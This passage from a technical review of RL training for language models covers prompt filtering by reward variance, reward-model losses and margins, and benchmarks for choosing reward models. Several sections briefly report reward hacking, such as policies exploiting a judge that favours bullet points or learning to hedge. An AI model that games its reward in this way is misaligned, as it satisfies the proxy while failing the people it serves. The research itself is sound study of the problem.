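In the agent study RAGEN-2, Wang and colleagues instead sample the usual number of answers, rank the prompts by observed reward variance and train only on the highest-ranked ones, without drawing replacements for the rest. They go down the ranking until the selected prompts account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two account for 11 of the total 12, or about 92%, so training uses only those two.

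Unlike dynamic sampling, this filter also removes groups with a weak signal, where the KL penalty and the entropy bonus would dominate the update. In tests on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it cut the time per step by 26–41% because it left fewer answers to compute gradients for.

With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average also rose with every other algorithm and model tested, although some individual tasks got worse.

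In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues sorted the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance at each step and trained a separate policy on each quarter. The success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. The large drop between the second and third quarters supports the theory. But prompts with different variances also differ in difficulty, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of variance.

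The filter helps only if prompts differ enough in reward variance. Wang and colleagues suggest checking this by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean, which requires only one batch of answers. This ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered success by 5 points. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern makes sense, because the filter mostly throws away useful data when all prompts have similar variance.

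### Learning from groups with identical scores

Filtering treats an all-wrong group as worthless, even though the policy has learned that its answers were wrong. Le and colleagues use this information in a method called RL-ZVP. It leaves mixed groups to ordinary GRPO and gives every token in an all-right group a positive advantage and every token in an all-wrong group a negative or zero one:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{all answers right}\\[2pt] -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_k-H_t\big) & \text{all answers wrong}\end{cases}$$

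Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's token probabilities at position $t$, which measures how undecided the policy was, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In correct answers, the reward goes mainly to high-entropy tokens. In wrong answers, high-entropy tokens receive the mildest penalty, so the policy can still explore other continuations from them.

A simplified version shows why this can work. Replace the entropy terms with a constant advantage of $+c$ for all-right groups and $-c$ for all-wrong ones. Averaged over many groups, the extra update is

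$$c\,\big[p^{G-1}+(1-p)^{G-1}\big]\,\nabla p$$

Both parts point toward a higher success rate, because the probabilities sum to one and making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely. But the update contains $\nabla p$, which goes to zero as $p$ does. If the policy almost never solves a prompt, a penalty for failure moves it away from its current answers without directing it to a better one.

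Le and colleagues tested RL-ZVP against filtering methods on six mathematics benchmarks. They gave the filtering methods either the same number of sampled answers as RL-ZVP or the same number of gradient steps, which required sampling 3 to 5 times as many answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Answers sampled | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1× | 31.1 | 49.9 |
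| Dynamic sampling | 1× | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 3–5× | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| GRESO | 1× | 29.6 | 35.9 |
| GRESO | 3–5× | 32.4 | 49.0 |
| RL-ZVP | 1× | 33.9 | 55.1 |

RL-ZVP did best with both models. Filtering with the same number of sampled answers scored low mostly because those runs took so few gradient steps. Dynamic sampling was no better than GRPO on the larger model, even with several times as many answers, which is more surprising given its 8-point gain in the original DAPO experiment. The benefit of dynamic sampling evidently depends on the model, the data and the rest of the training setup.

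If the policy can't find a correct answer, a stronger model can supply one. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds supervised finetuning on a teacher's correct solutions during RL training, but only for prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the teacher's help in the prompt instead. With this method, a model with 0.8 billion parameters had an average text score of 33.1, compared with 28.7 under GRPO, and a model with 2 billion scored 50.4, compared with 47.4.

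### Variance among system prompts

A developer can also improve a model without changing its weights by searching for a better system prompt (the general instructions that precede each user's request). Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning in *p1*. One language model writes candidate system prompts, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed, answers questions with each one. The reward for a system prompt is the share of correct answers.

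The policy is now the model that writes system prompts, so it can learn only from differences between their rewards. With $N$ system prompts, $M$ answers to one question under each, and a true success rate of $p_n$ under system prompt $n$, the expected variance of the measured rewards is

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Mean}_n[\,p_n(1-p_n)\,]}{M}\;+\;\mathrm{Var}_n[\,p_n\,]$$

The mean and variance are over the $N$ system prompts. The first term, the variance among responses, comes from luck in sampling, while the second, the variance among system prompts, comes from real differences in quality. Suppose 8 of 16 system prompts have a success rate of 45% and the other 8 have a success rate of 55%. Real differences then account for 1% of the variance with one response per system prompt, and 26% with 32.

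Gao and colleagues trained on each of ten AIME questions separately, with three runs per question. The gain in training reward rose roughly in line with the variance among system prompts. But training on all 30 questions from AIME 2024 produced no improvement, because different system prompts worked better on different questions, so the differences averaged out.

The p1 method searches for a small set of questions with high variance among system prompts. Training a 4-billion-parameter model's system prompt on the best pair of questions raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%, while training it on all 30 questions raised accuracy only to 47.2%. The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. Another pair raised accuracy to 50.1%, and training on one question alone lowered it to 45.0%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best pair raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

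On IFBench, where a good system prompt tends to help with most requests, training on a selected subset gave worse results. Training on all 64 requests raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on only four raised it to 35.7%. The smaller set produced a larger gain in training reward, so the system prompt had overfitted. High reward variance can indicate that a request is easy to learn from, but not that what is learned will generalize to other requests.

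### Hard prompts and noisy prompts

One objection to filtering is that it drops the prompts the policy could learn most from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection to dynamic sampling, arguing that with a fixed group size, hard prompts nearly always produce all-wrong groups, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Its method gives hard prompts more samples, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. A 50% chance of at least one correct answer takes 69 samples at a success rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

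Pilot-Commit is stricter than dynamic sampling in this respect. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 64 answers have a 96% chance of including at least one success. But 16 pilot answers have an 81% chance of including fewer than two, in which case the method postpones the prompt. Postponement is harmless if progress on easier prompts raises the success rate before the next pass. Otherwise the prompt may never get a full group. In Kim and colleagues' tests, however, removing the lower limit slightly reduced accuracy, as did tripling it, so at some point extra attempts at hard prompts stop being worthwhile.

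Another approach is to produce more varied answers to prompts that would otherwise have little or no reward variance. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to that prompt's history and reports better results in mathematics. Raising the temperature failed in 2023, but the researchers raised it for every prompt and used models that often didn't attempt the task, so the two findings don't contradict each other. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) widened exploration, which reduced the rate of zero-variance groups by 17%.

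Filters that select for high variance may favor noisy prompts, because noise also increases variance. Wang and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake by making the agent's moves increasingly random. Filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% and above, where high variance mostly reflected luck. p1 avoids part of the problem by estimating the variance among responses and subtracting it before choosing questions.

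Wrong reference answers are harder to detect. If the answer key is wrong, a prompt can look very hard because the policy is marked correct only when it happens to make the same mistake. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts, which would reinforce these mistakes. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), a report on a model that reads documents, gives possible errors in the reference data as one reason to exclude prompts with very low average rewards.

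### From right-or-wrong rewards to learned reward models

Almost all this evidence comes from verifiable rewards, and little of it transfers directly to learned reward models. Their scores rarely tie, so the formula for wasted groups doesn't apply and DAPO's rule would discard almost nothing. A filter would instead have to drop groups whose reward variance is below some threshold, and the right threshold depends on the reward scale.

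A learned reward model also breaks the link between variance and difficulty. With right-or-wrong rewards, a variance near 0.25 means the policy succeeds about half the time. With a learned reward model, it could mean that the policy's answers differ in quality, that the reward model favors hedging, or that a few answers are gibberish. Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of the variance but doesn't show what causes it. p1's subtraction doesn't help either, because it removes the effect of luck in sampling, whereas a reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same kind of answer. Kim and colleagues describe extending their method to learned reward models as its most immediate open problem.

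The closest evidence comes from *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses learned reward models to select prompts but trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without policy gradients. It ranks prompts by how much the reward model's preferences vary between pairs of answers. In one experiment, training on human-labeled pairs from the top 10% of prompts gave a better final model than training on all of them. The model trained on all the data peaked after seeing 64% of it, more than six times as much data as the top 10%. Selecting prompts this way was also more robust than selecting them by the gap between rewards, especially with the least reliable reward model, which had 1 billion parameters.

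This shows that a learned reward model's scores can identify useful prompts. But in that experiment people had chosen the better answer in each pair, so an error in the reward model could at worst select an unhelpful prompt. In policy gradient training, the same scores would both select the prompts and determine which answers become more likely. If the reward model scored hedged answers far above equally good direct ones, prompts that draw both kinds of answer would have high reward variance and pass the filter, and training on them would make the policy hedge more.

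## Training reward models that separate a policy's own answers

If a reward model scores a policy's good and mediocre answers almost alike, a developer can choose better prompts, which doesn't change how the model scores the answers to them, or train the reward model differently. Razin and colleagues left open how to train it so that reward variance rises usefully, but suggested larger margins during training as one possibility.

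### Where the gaps between scores come from

If a share $p$ of annotators prefer one answer to another and the two scores can take any value, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the first answer's score exceeds the second's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is 0.20 when 55% of annotators prefer the first answer, 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%. If all of them prefer it, or the developer replaces split votes with the majority choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

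These targets apply only to pairs in the preference data. Public datasets often pair answers from different models, and those answers may differ in obvious ways such as length or formatting. A reward model can learn to score those differences and still learn little that helps it separate two answers from the same policy.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and proposes training ordinary binary classifiers instead of Bradley-Terry models. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling but not for policy gradient.

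### Preference pairs from the policy itself

The most direct remedy is to sample both answers in each pair from the initial policy. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, this raised reward variance and on-policy accuracy but lowered off-policy accuracy.

Most of the drop in off-policy accuracy came from removing the last quarter of the dataset pairs. Raising the share of on-policy pairs from zero to 75% lowered off-policy accuracy by only 3 points, but going from 75% to 100% lowered it by another 10 and added just 0.4 points of on-policy accuracy. The reward model trained on half of each, which was the most effective teacher over the first epoch, lost almost no off-policy accuracy. Off-policy accuracy may help because training moves the policy away from its initial answers, and a reward model trained only on those answers may score the new ones badly.

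This experiment linked measured reward variance to policy training, but it couldn't separate the effect of variance from that of on-policy accuracy. The approach also requires new labels for each policy.

### Margins in the loss

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, popularized a change to the loss itself. Its annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and the developers subtracted a margin $m$ that depended on this rating:

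$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version with margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss pushes the two scores apart with a force of $\sigma(m-\text{gap})$, where $m$ is the margin and the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. At a gap of 1, the force is 0.27 without a margin and 0.88 with a margin of 3.

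A margin multiplies some gaps by a larger factor than others, so it does more than change the reward scale. The table gives the gap that minimizes the loss for a single pair when every vote carries the same margin.

| Annotators who prefer the better answer | Gap, no margin | Gap, margin of 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.55 | 7.7-fold |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.70 | 3.4-fold |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.89 | 2.0-fold |

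A uniform margin therefore widens the reward gap most between answers of nearly equal quality. This would raise reward variance, but much of the increase could be the spurious variance that Viswanathan and colleagues warn about. Llama 2's graded margins reduce this risk because they add no margin for pairs with a negligible difference.

Some papers use "margin" for a number that multiplies the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a multiplier of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much the two answers differ in quality. A multiplier makes a pair count more in training but doesn't change its target reward gap, which is 1.10 when 75% of labels favor one answer. It can still widen gaps when the training run is short, or when all the labels agree and the target is infinite.

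Other methods calculate the margin automatically. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes it larger when two answers have similar meanings and the reward model gives them similar scores. A policy's answers to one prompt are often similar in both ways, so the method should widen the gaps between their scores where this would help policy gradient, although some of those answers may be equally good.

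*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) nearly reverses this rule for role-playing dialogue. Its reward model can still generate text, and the margin measures how much better the model predicts the chosen answer than the rejected one. When the model predicts the rejected answer better, the margin is negative and the loss requires less separation between the two answers. ChARM thus treats a difficult pair as a possible labeling mistake, while APLOT treats it as something the reward model has yet to learn.

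Li, Feng and colleagues report clearer separation between chosen and rejected answers, and better policies after RLHF. But separation on preference pairs differs from reward variance on a policy's own samples, so this doesn't establish that variance caused the improvement. ChARM ranked preferences 13% better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Fang and colleagues then used its scores for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of answers, so their result can't show whether wider reward gaps speed up policy gradient.

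### Graded preference labels

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose margins by intuition. They instead learn a set of thresholds $\zeta_k$ that divide the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each level on the annotators' scale. For a gap $s$ and a positive level $k$, the probability of that label is

$$P(k\mid s)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s)$$

with $\zeta_{k+1}$ infinite for the highest level. Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap of 2 then gives "slightly better" a probability of 20%, "better" 35% and "significantly better" 27%. Unlike a margin, this loss also penalizes gaps that are too large. A pair labeled "slightly better" pulls a gap of 10 back down, and a tie pulls the gap toward zero. In principle, this could increase useful variance while limiting the spurious kind.

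The data alone don't determine the reward scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every gap lies in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same constant above 1 lowers the loss further. They keep the scale from growing indefinitely by penalizing large thresholds. The absolute size of a gap then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, but the ratio of one gap to another still reflects the labels.

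They tested three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. In one of these settings, it made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and its average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs was 0.5, compared with 3.8. Part of the reduction in the gap may only reflect a smaller score scale, since the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scores.

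Better evidence that the gaps carry information comes from held-out pairs, where the model predicted the strength of preference to within one level 72.5% of the time. A reward model trained with margins did so only 48.7% of the time when the researchers fitted thresholds to it afterward. These experiments evaluate reward models rather than policies, so they don't show whether the better-calibrated gaps raise reward variance or improve RLHF.

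### Ensembles

Developers usually combine reward models to limit reward hacking, but Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble may also less often give nearly the same reward to all of a policy's answers to a prompt. If each of four models did this on a random fifth of prompts, all four would do it on only 0.16% of them. Real reward models often learn from similar data, so the prompts where they do this probably overlap far more.

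Averaging also weakens the signal. If only one of the four models separates the answers to a prompt, the average has a quarter of that model's reward standard deviation and a sixteenth of its variance. Taking the lowest of the four scores is more cautious, but it removes the signal altogether if one model gives every answer the same score and that score is lower than any from the other three.

Razin and colleagues didn't test ensembles, and they note that earlier work on combining reward models hadn't considered the effect on policy gradient. The benefit for learning speed is therefore still theoretical.

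### Updating the reward model during training

Even a reward model trained on on-policy pairs can become flat later, as the policy's answers grow more alike. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, address this with R2M, a reward model that changes along with the policy. In addition to the text, it reads the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the policy computes internally while processing an answer. Each training step adds two operations to ordinary RLHF:

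1. An attention layer combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer before scoring it. The hidden states count for little at first and more as training proceeds.
2. After the policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new preference pair. It uses these pairs to update only the attention layer and the final scoring layer.

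The procedure requires no new labels, so the reward model learns from its own rankings. If it confidently scores a bad answer highest, the update can reinforce the mistake.

Huang and colleagues add a second term to the Bradley-Terry loss to counter nearly identical scores. It standardizes the scores in each group, applies a softmax and penalizes the entropy of the result. Standardizing divides out the spread, so this term can't raise reward variance by itself. Its value is 0.79 for scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, and also for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. It rises to 1.06 for scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so minimizing it favors a single top score even when two answers are equally good. Only the Bradley-Terry term directly widens the gap between the top and bottom scores.

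The paper argues that random differences between equally good answers cancel out over many groups, but a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature wouldn't.

R2M did improve policies. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with RLOO.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
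| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

Updating the scoring layer accounts for some of the gain, and the hidden states seem to contribute more. The entropy term adds 2.2 points. R2M was also more accurate than the original reward model on held-out preference pairs (78.6% versus 72.3%). Policies may therefore have improved because the rankings were better, because the scores were further apart, or both. The reported win rates and accuracies can't distinguish these explanations because they don't measure reward variance on the policy's answers.

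### A mean and an uncertainty for each answer

When annotators disagree, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares can only shrink the gap. A 60–40 split gives a target of 0.41, whether the answers are nearly equal in quality or differ greatly in ways that divide opinion. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* avoids this by predicting a mean $r$ and an uncertainty $s$ for each answer:

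$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A mean gap of 1 now gives a 60–40 split if each answer has an uncertainty of about 2.8. This uncertainty is separate from reward variance. If every answer had a mean of 1 and an uncertainty of 5, the reward variance in training on the means would be zero.

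Preference pairs can't determine both numbers, because multiplying every mean and uncertainty by the same factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore adds two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$. Labels show whether each answer exceeds each threshold, which amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

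$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that has a 90% chance of exceeding the first and a 30% chance of exceeding the second has a mean of 0.42 and an uncertainty of 1.11. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so the model may also learn from the anchors which prompts tend to get good answers, but these differences between prompts cancel in the advantage.

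In the PPO experiment, reward models with 3 billion parameters trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the ground truth. The anchored models performed well throughout. A model with means and uncertainties but no anchors quickly led to reward hacking, as did a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. An external reward model or a language model judge generated the anchor labels, so that extra supervision may explain some of the benefit.

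Majority labels produced larger gaps than vote shares did, and a higher RewardBench accuracy (75.9% compared with 71.7%), yet the policy soon deteriorated. This suggests that wide gaps shouldn't be treated as a goal. Larger scores also weaken the relative effect of a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, which may have contributed to the deterioration. PPO produced better policies with anchors, but the results don't show that the improvement came from the spread of the mean rewards over the policy's answers.

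### Whether denser rewards help

"Dense" can mean that whole answers receive more finely graded scores. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of prompts whose sampled answers don't all score the same, because GRPO learns nothing from the reward when they do. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to avoid ties by giving partial credit and removing prompts with fewer than four grading criteria. If an answer meets each criterion independently 90% of the time and all criteria count equally, eight answers all tie in 43% of groups with one criterion, but in only 3% with four. A learned reward model's scores rarely tie, so *SCOPE-RL*'s measure reveals little about how well such a model separates answers.

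A dense reward can also score the steps within an answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this on mathematics problems. They cut each answer at five points, had the policy complete it several times from each cut, and used the share of correct completions to estimate the chance of success at that point. Each segment's credit is the change in that chance. This can give a signal even when all the original answers fail, as long as some completions succeed.

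With four completions per cut, this dense reward beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the completions made up 91% of all generated tokens. With equal token budgets, GRPO ran for 584 updates and the dense reward for 50, and the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. Using one completion per cut reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal time.

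Singh and colleagues preregistered their main comparisons and repeated them with many random seeds, so their results are strong evidence against the sampling method they used. They are weaker evidence against a learned reward model that scores steps with little compute. The study doesn't test whether higher reward variance helps, because it changes how credit is distributed within an answer rather than how far apart a reward model scores whole answers.

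### How far the open question has been answered

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) responds to Razin and colleagues, but it adjusts the rewards after scoring instead of retraining the reward model. It proves that the adjustment can raise reward variance under the initial policy, and infers from their theorem that training will be faster. But the theorem gives only a minimum training time, and in Shang and colleagues' five-answer example, training was far slower with the reward that had the higher initial variance. The method also trains with GRPO, which divides out part of any increase in spread.

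On-policy preference pairs are the best-supported way to raise reward variance through reward model training, though even there accuracy rose along with variance. To test margins and graded labels directly, researchers could train several reward models on the same on-policy pairs and change only the loss. They could then select models with similar on-policy accuracy but different reward variance, measured on a common scale, and compare how quickly training a policy with each model raises the ground truth reward.

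## Predicting which reward model will train a policy well

A developer has to choose a reward model before training, using a test that takes less compute than a full run. To evaluate such a test, researchers train the same policy with several reward models and check whether the test ranked the models in the same order as the training results. The usual statistic is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Some studies also report regret, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model that scores highest on the test.

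### Early doubts about accuracy

In 2024, several groups, including Ivison and colleagues, reported that more accurate reward models didn't reliably produce better policies. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with automatic evaluation metrics, notes that researchers have mostly attributed this to reward models generalizing badly or relying on spurious features.

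In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy in each of three tasks. They trained three sizes of T5, a small language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions, with separate experiments for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models for each task had trained for different numbers of steps, and their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

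The paradox may be partly an artifact of the experiment's design. The reward models that judged the final policies had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the most accurate ones used in training. The researchers also looked for the best result over many combinations of reward model and training time. If most candidates are moderately accurate and only a few are more accurate, a moderately accurate one will often produce the best result by chance.

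Chen and colleagues also compared the rewards that the best teacher and the most accurate reward model gave during training. The best teacher's rewards varied more for relevance and completeness but less for factuality. This only weakly supports the variance view, because the comparison apparently mixes differences between answers to one prompt with differences between prompts and changes over time.

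Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled test. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model served once as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain from training a policy on the proxy as a fraction of the gain from training it on the ground truth.

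Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. These correlations are clear, but equally accurate reward models could still produce quite different policies. The experiment's design also favors accuracy as a predictor, because the ten reward models differed mainly in the amount of label noise.

Wen and colleagues then changed the test pairs to see what would improve the prediction:

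- Rewriting more of the test prompts, so that they differed from the prompts used in training, steadily weakened the correlation for PPO.
- For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one. This fits the earlier argument that a reward model most needs to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better.
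- Using more answers per prompt raised the correlation, even with the same labeling budget.
- Sampling the test answers from the policy itself didn't consistently help. The correlation was 0.65 for PPO, slightly above the original 0.61, but 0.64 for best-of-N, below the original 0.75.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from new human prompts rather than prompts from existing evaluations of language models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which leaves more room to tell strong ones apart. Malik and colleagues describe RewardBench 2 scores as highly correlated with downstream performance.

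*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmark scores correlate strongly with best-of-N performance but often fail to predict how well a policy does after RLHF. This fits the theory, since of the two methods only policy gradient uses the gaps between rewards. The paper also notes that an earlier study by Frick and colleagues compared reward model metrics with policies trained by DPO on fixed pairs of answers, so its results may not carry over to a policy that keeps producing new answers.

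*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that reward models that score each reasoning step are often better at selecting solutions than those that score whole answers, but that their advantage is less clear in online reinforcement learning, where using them can lead to severe reward hacking. The survey recommends testing a reward model in conditions close to its intended use.

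### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write an explanation before choosing between two answers. The two models had almost the same benchmark accuracy: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference. The researchers then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving under Qwen3-14B and deteriorated sharply under RRM-32B.

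The judges differed much more in their explanations than in their verdicts. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an unsound reason, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. The share was 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can learn to produce bullet points without becoming more empathetic, so it can easily exploit a judge that relies on them.

Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and the right reason. A stronger model, Gemini-3-Pro, writes the reference reasons and checks the judges' reasons against them. Across seven judges, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average benchmark score, depending on the benchmark, and fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

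Much of that contrast depends on RRM-32B. Across the other six judges, the recalculated correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks useless. However, accuracy did not identify RRM-32B as the one judge that ruined the policy, and choosing such a judge is the mistake a developer most needs to avoid. Fidelity also can't be measured for an ordinary reward model that outputs only a number, since there are no reasons to check.

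### Benchmarks matched to the task

A benchmark may also fail to predict a policy's performance because it tests the wrong skill. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark that covers ten cultures and tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, once with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting policies on cultural tasks in several languages.

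Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results (a correlation below 0.32), while CARB scores explained more than 60% (a correlation above 0.77). The study, one of the larger ones of its kind with 17 reward models, shows that accuracy can predict training results well when the benchmark matches the task. It doesn't show that CARB is better in general, because the final evaluation was cultural and M-RewardBench tests general abilities.

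*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for individual users' preferences. Both answers in each pair are of high general quality, but only one meets the user's own criteria. Scores on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalized benchmarks.

This evidence is much weaker because the comparison uses only six reward models and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't make up for the small number of reward models.

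### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues base harm-aware accuracy on their finding that a wrong score is usually benign if it is below the policy's average. If a reward model scores a rejected answer above the preferred one but below that average, the measure doesn't count the error. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\bar V_P(x)$ for the policy's estimated average proxy reward on the prompt, harm-aware accuracy is

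$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r_P)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal S}\mathbb 1\Big[r_P(x,y^-)<\max\big\{r_P(x,y^+),\,\bar V_P(x)\big\}\Big]$$

where $\mathcal S$ is now the set of test pairs. If the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, ordinary accuracy always counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts it when the policy's average is 0.3 but not when the average is 0.6.

With an average of 0.6, training also pushes down the preferred answer, and harm-aware accuracy does not count the harm this does if that answer is excellent. A reward model that scores every test answer below the policy's average gets a perfect harm-aware accuracy, however it ranks them.

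To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts. They used RLOO for two passes over the prompts and standardized the rewards in every batch, so differences in overall reward scale shouldn't explain the results. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table gives rank correlations and regrets calculated from the paper's results for each reward model. The first column uses RewardBench 2 prompts, and the other columns use prompts from the training set.

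| Policy | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy is clearly better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies, where choosing by it gives the best reward model both times. It makes no difference for Qwen, which is a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Qwen's answers probably score so low that a rejected answer from the dataset rarely falls below their average, so the exemption hardly ever applies. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy gives a worse reward model than choosing by ordinary accuracy. All the correlations for both measures on the training prompts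 are below 0.4, and with 13 reward models even 0.4 could easily be chance.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts for all four policies. Choosing by it would have meant using the same reward model each time, with a regret of 6% for Qwen and 24–28% for the other three. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers that the policy is likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help.

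The riskiest reward model in these experiments was internlm2-1_8b-reward. It was the best of the 13 for OLMo, raising the ground truth reward by 0.28. But it lowered the ground truth reward for Llama-3.2-1B by 1.95, and the trained policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its own starting point when a GPT model judged the answers. It also severely degraded the Qwen policy. Its accuracy on the training prompts, which was 82.8% and ranked sixth of the 13, did not predict these failures.

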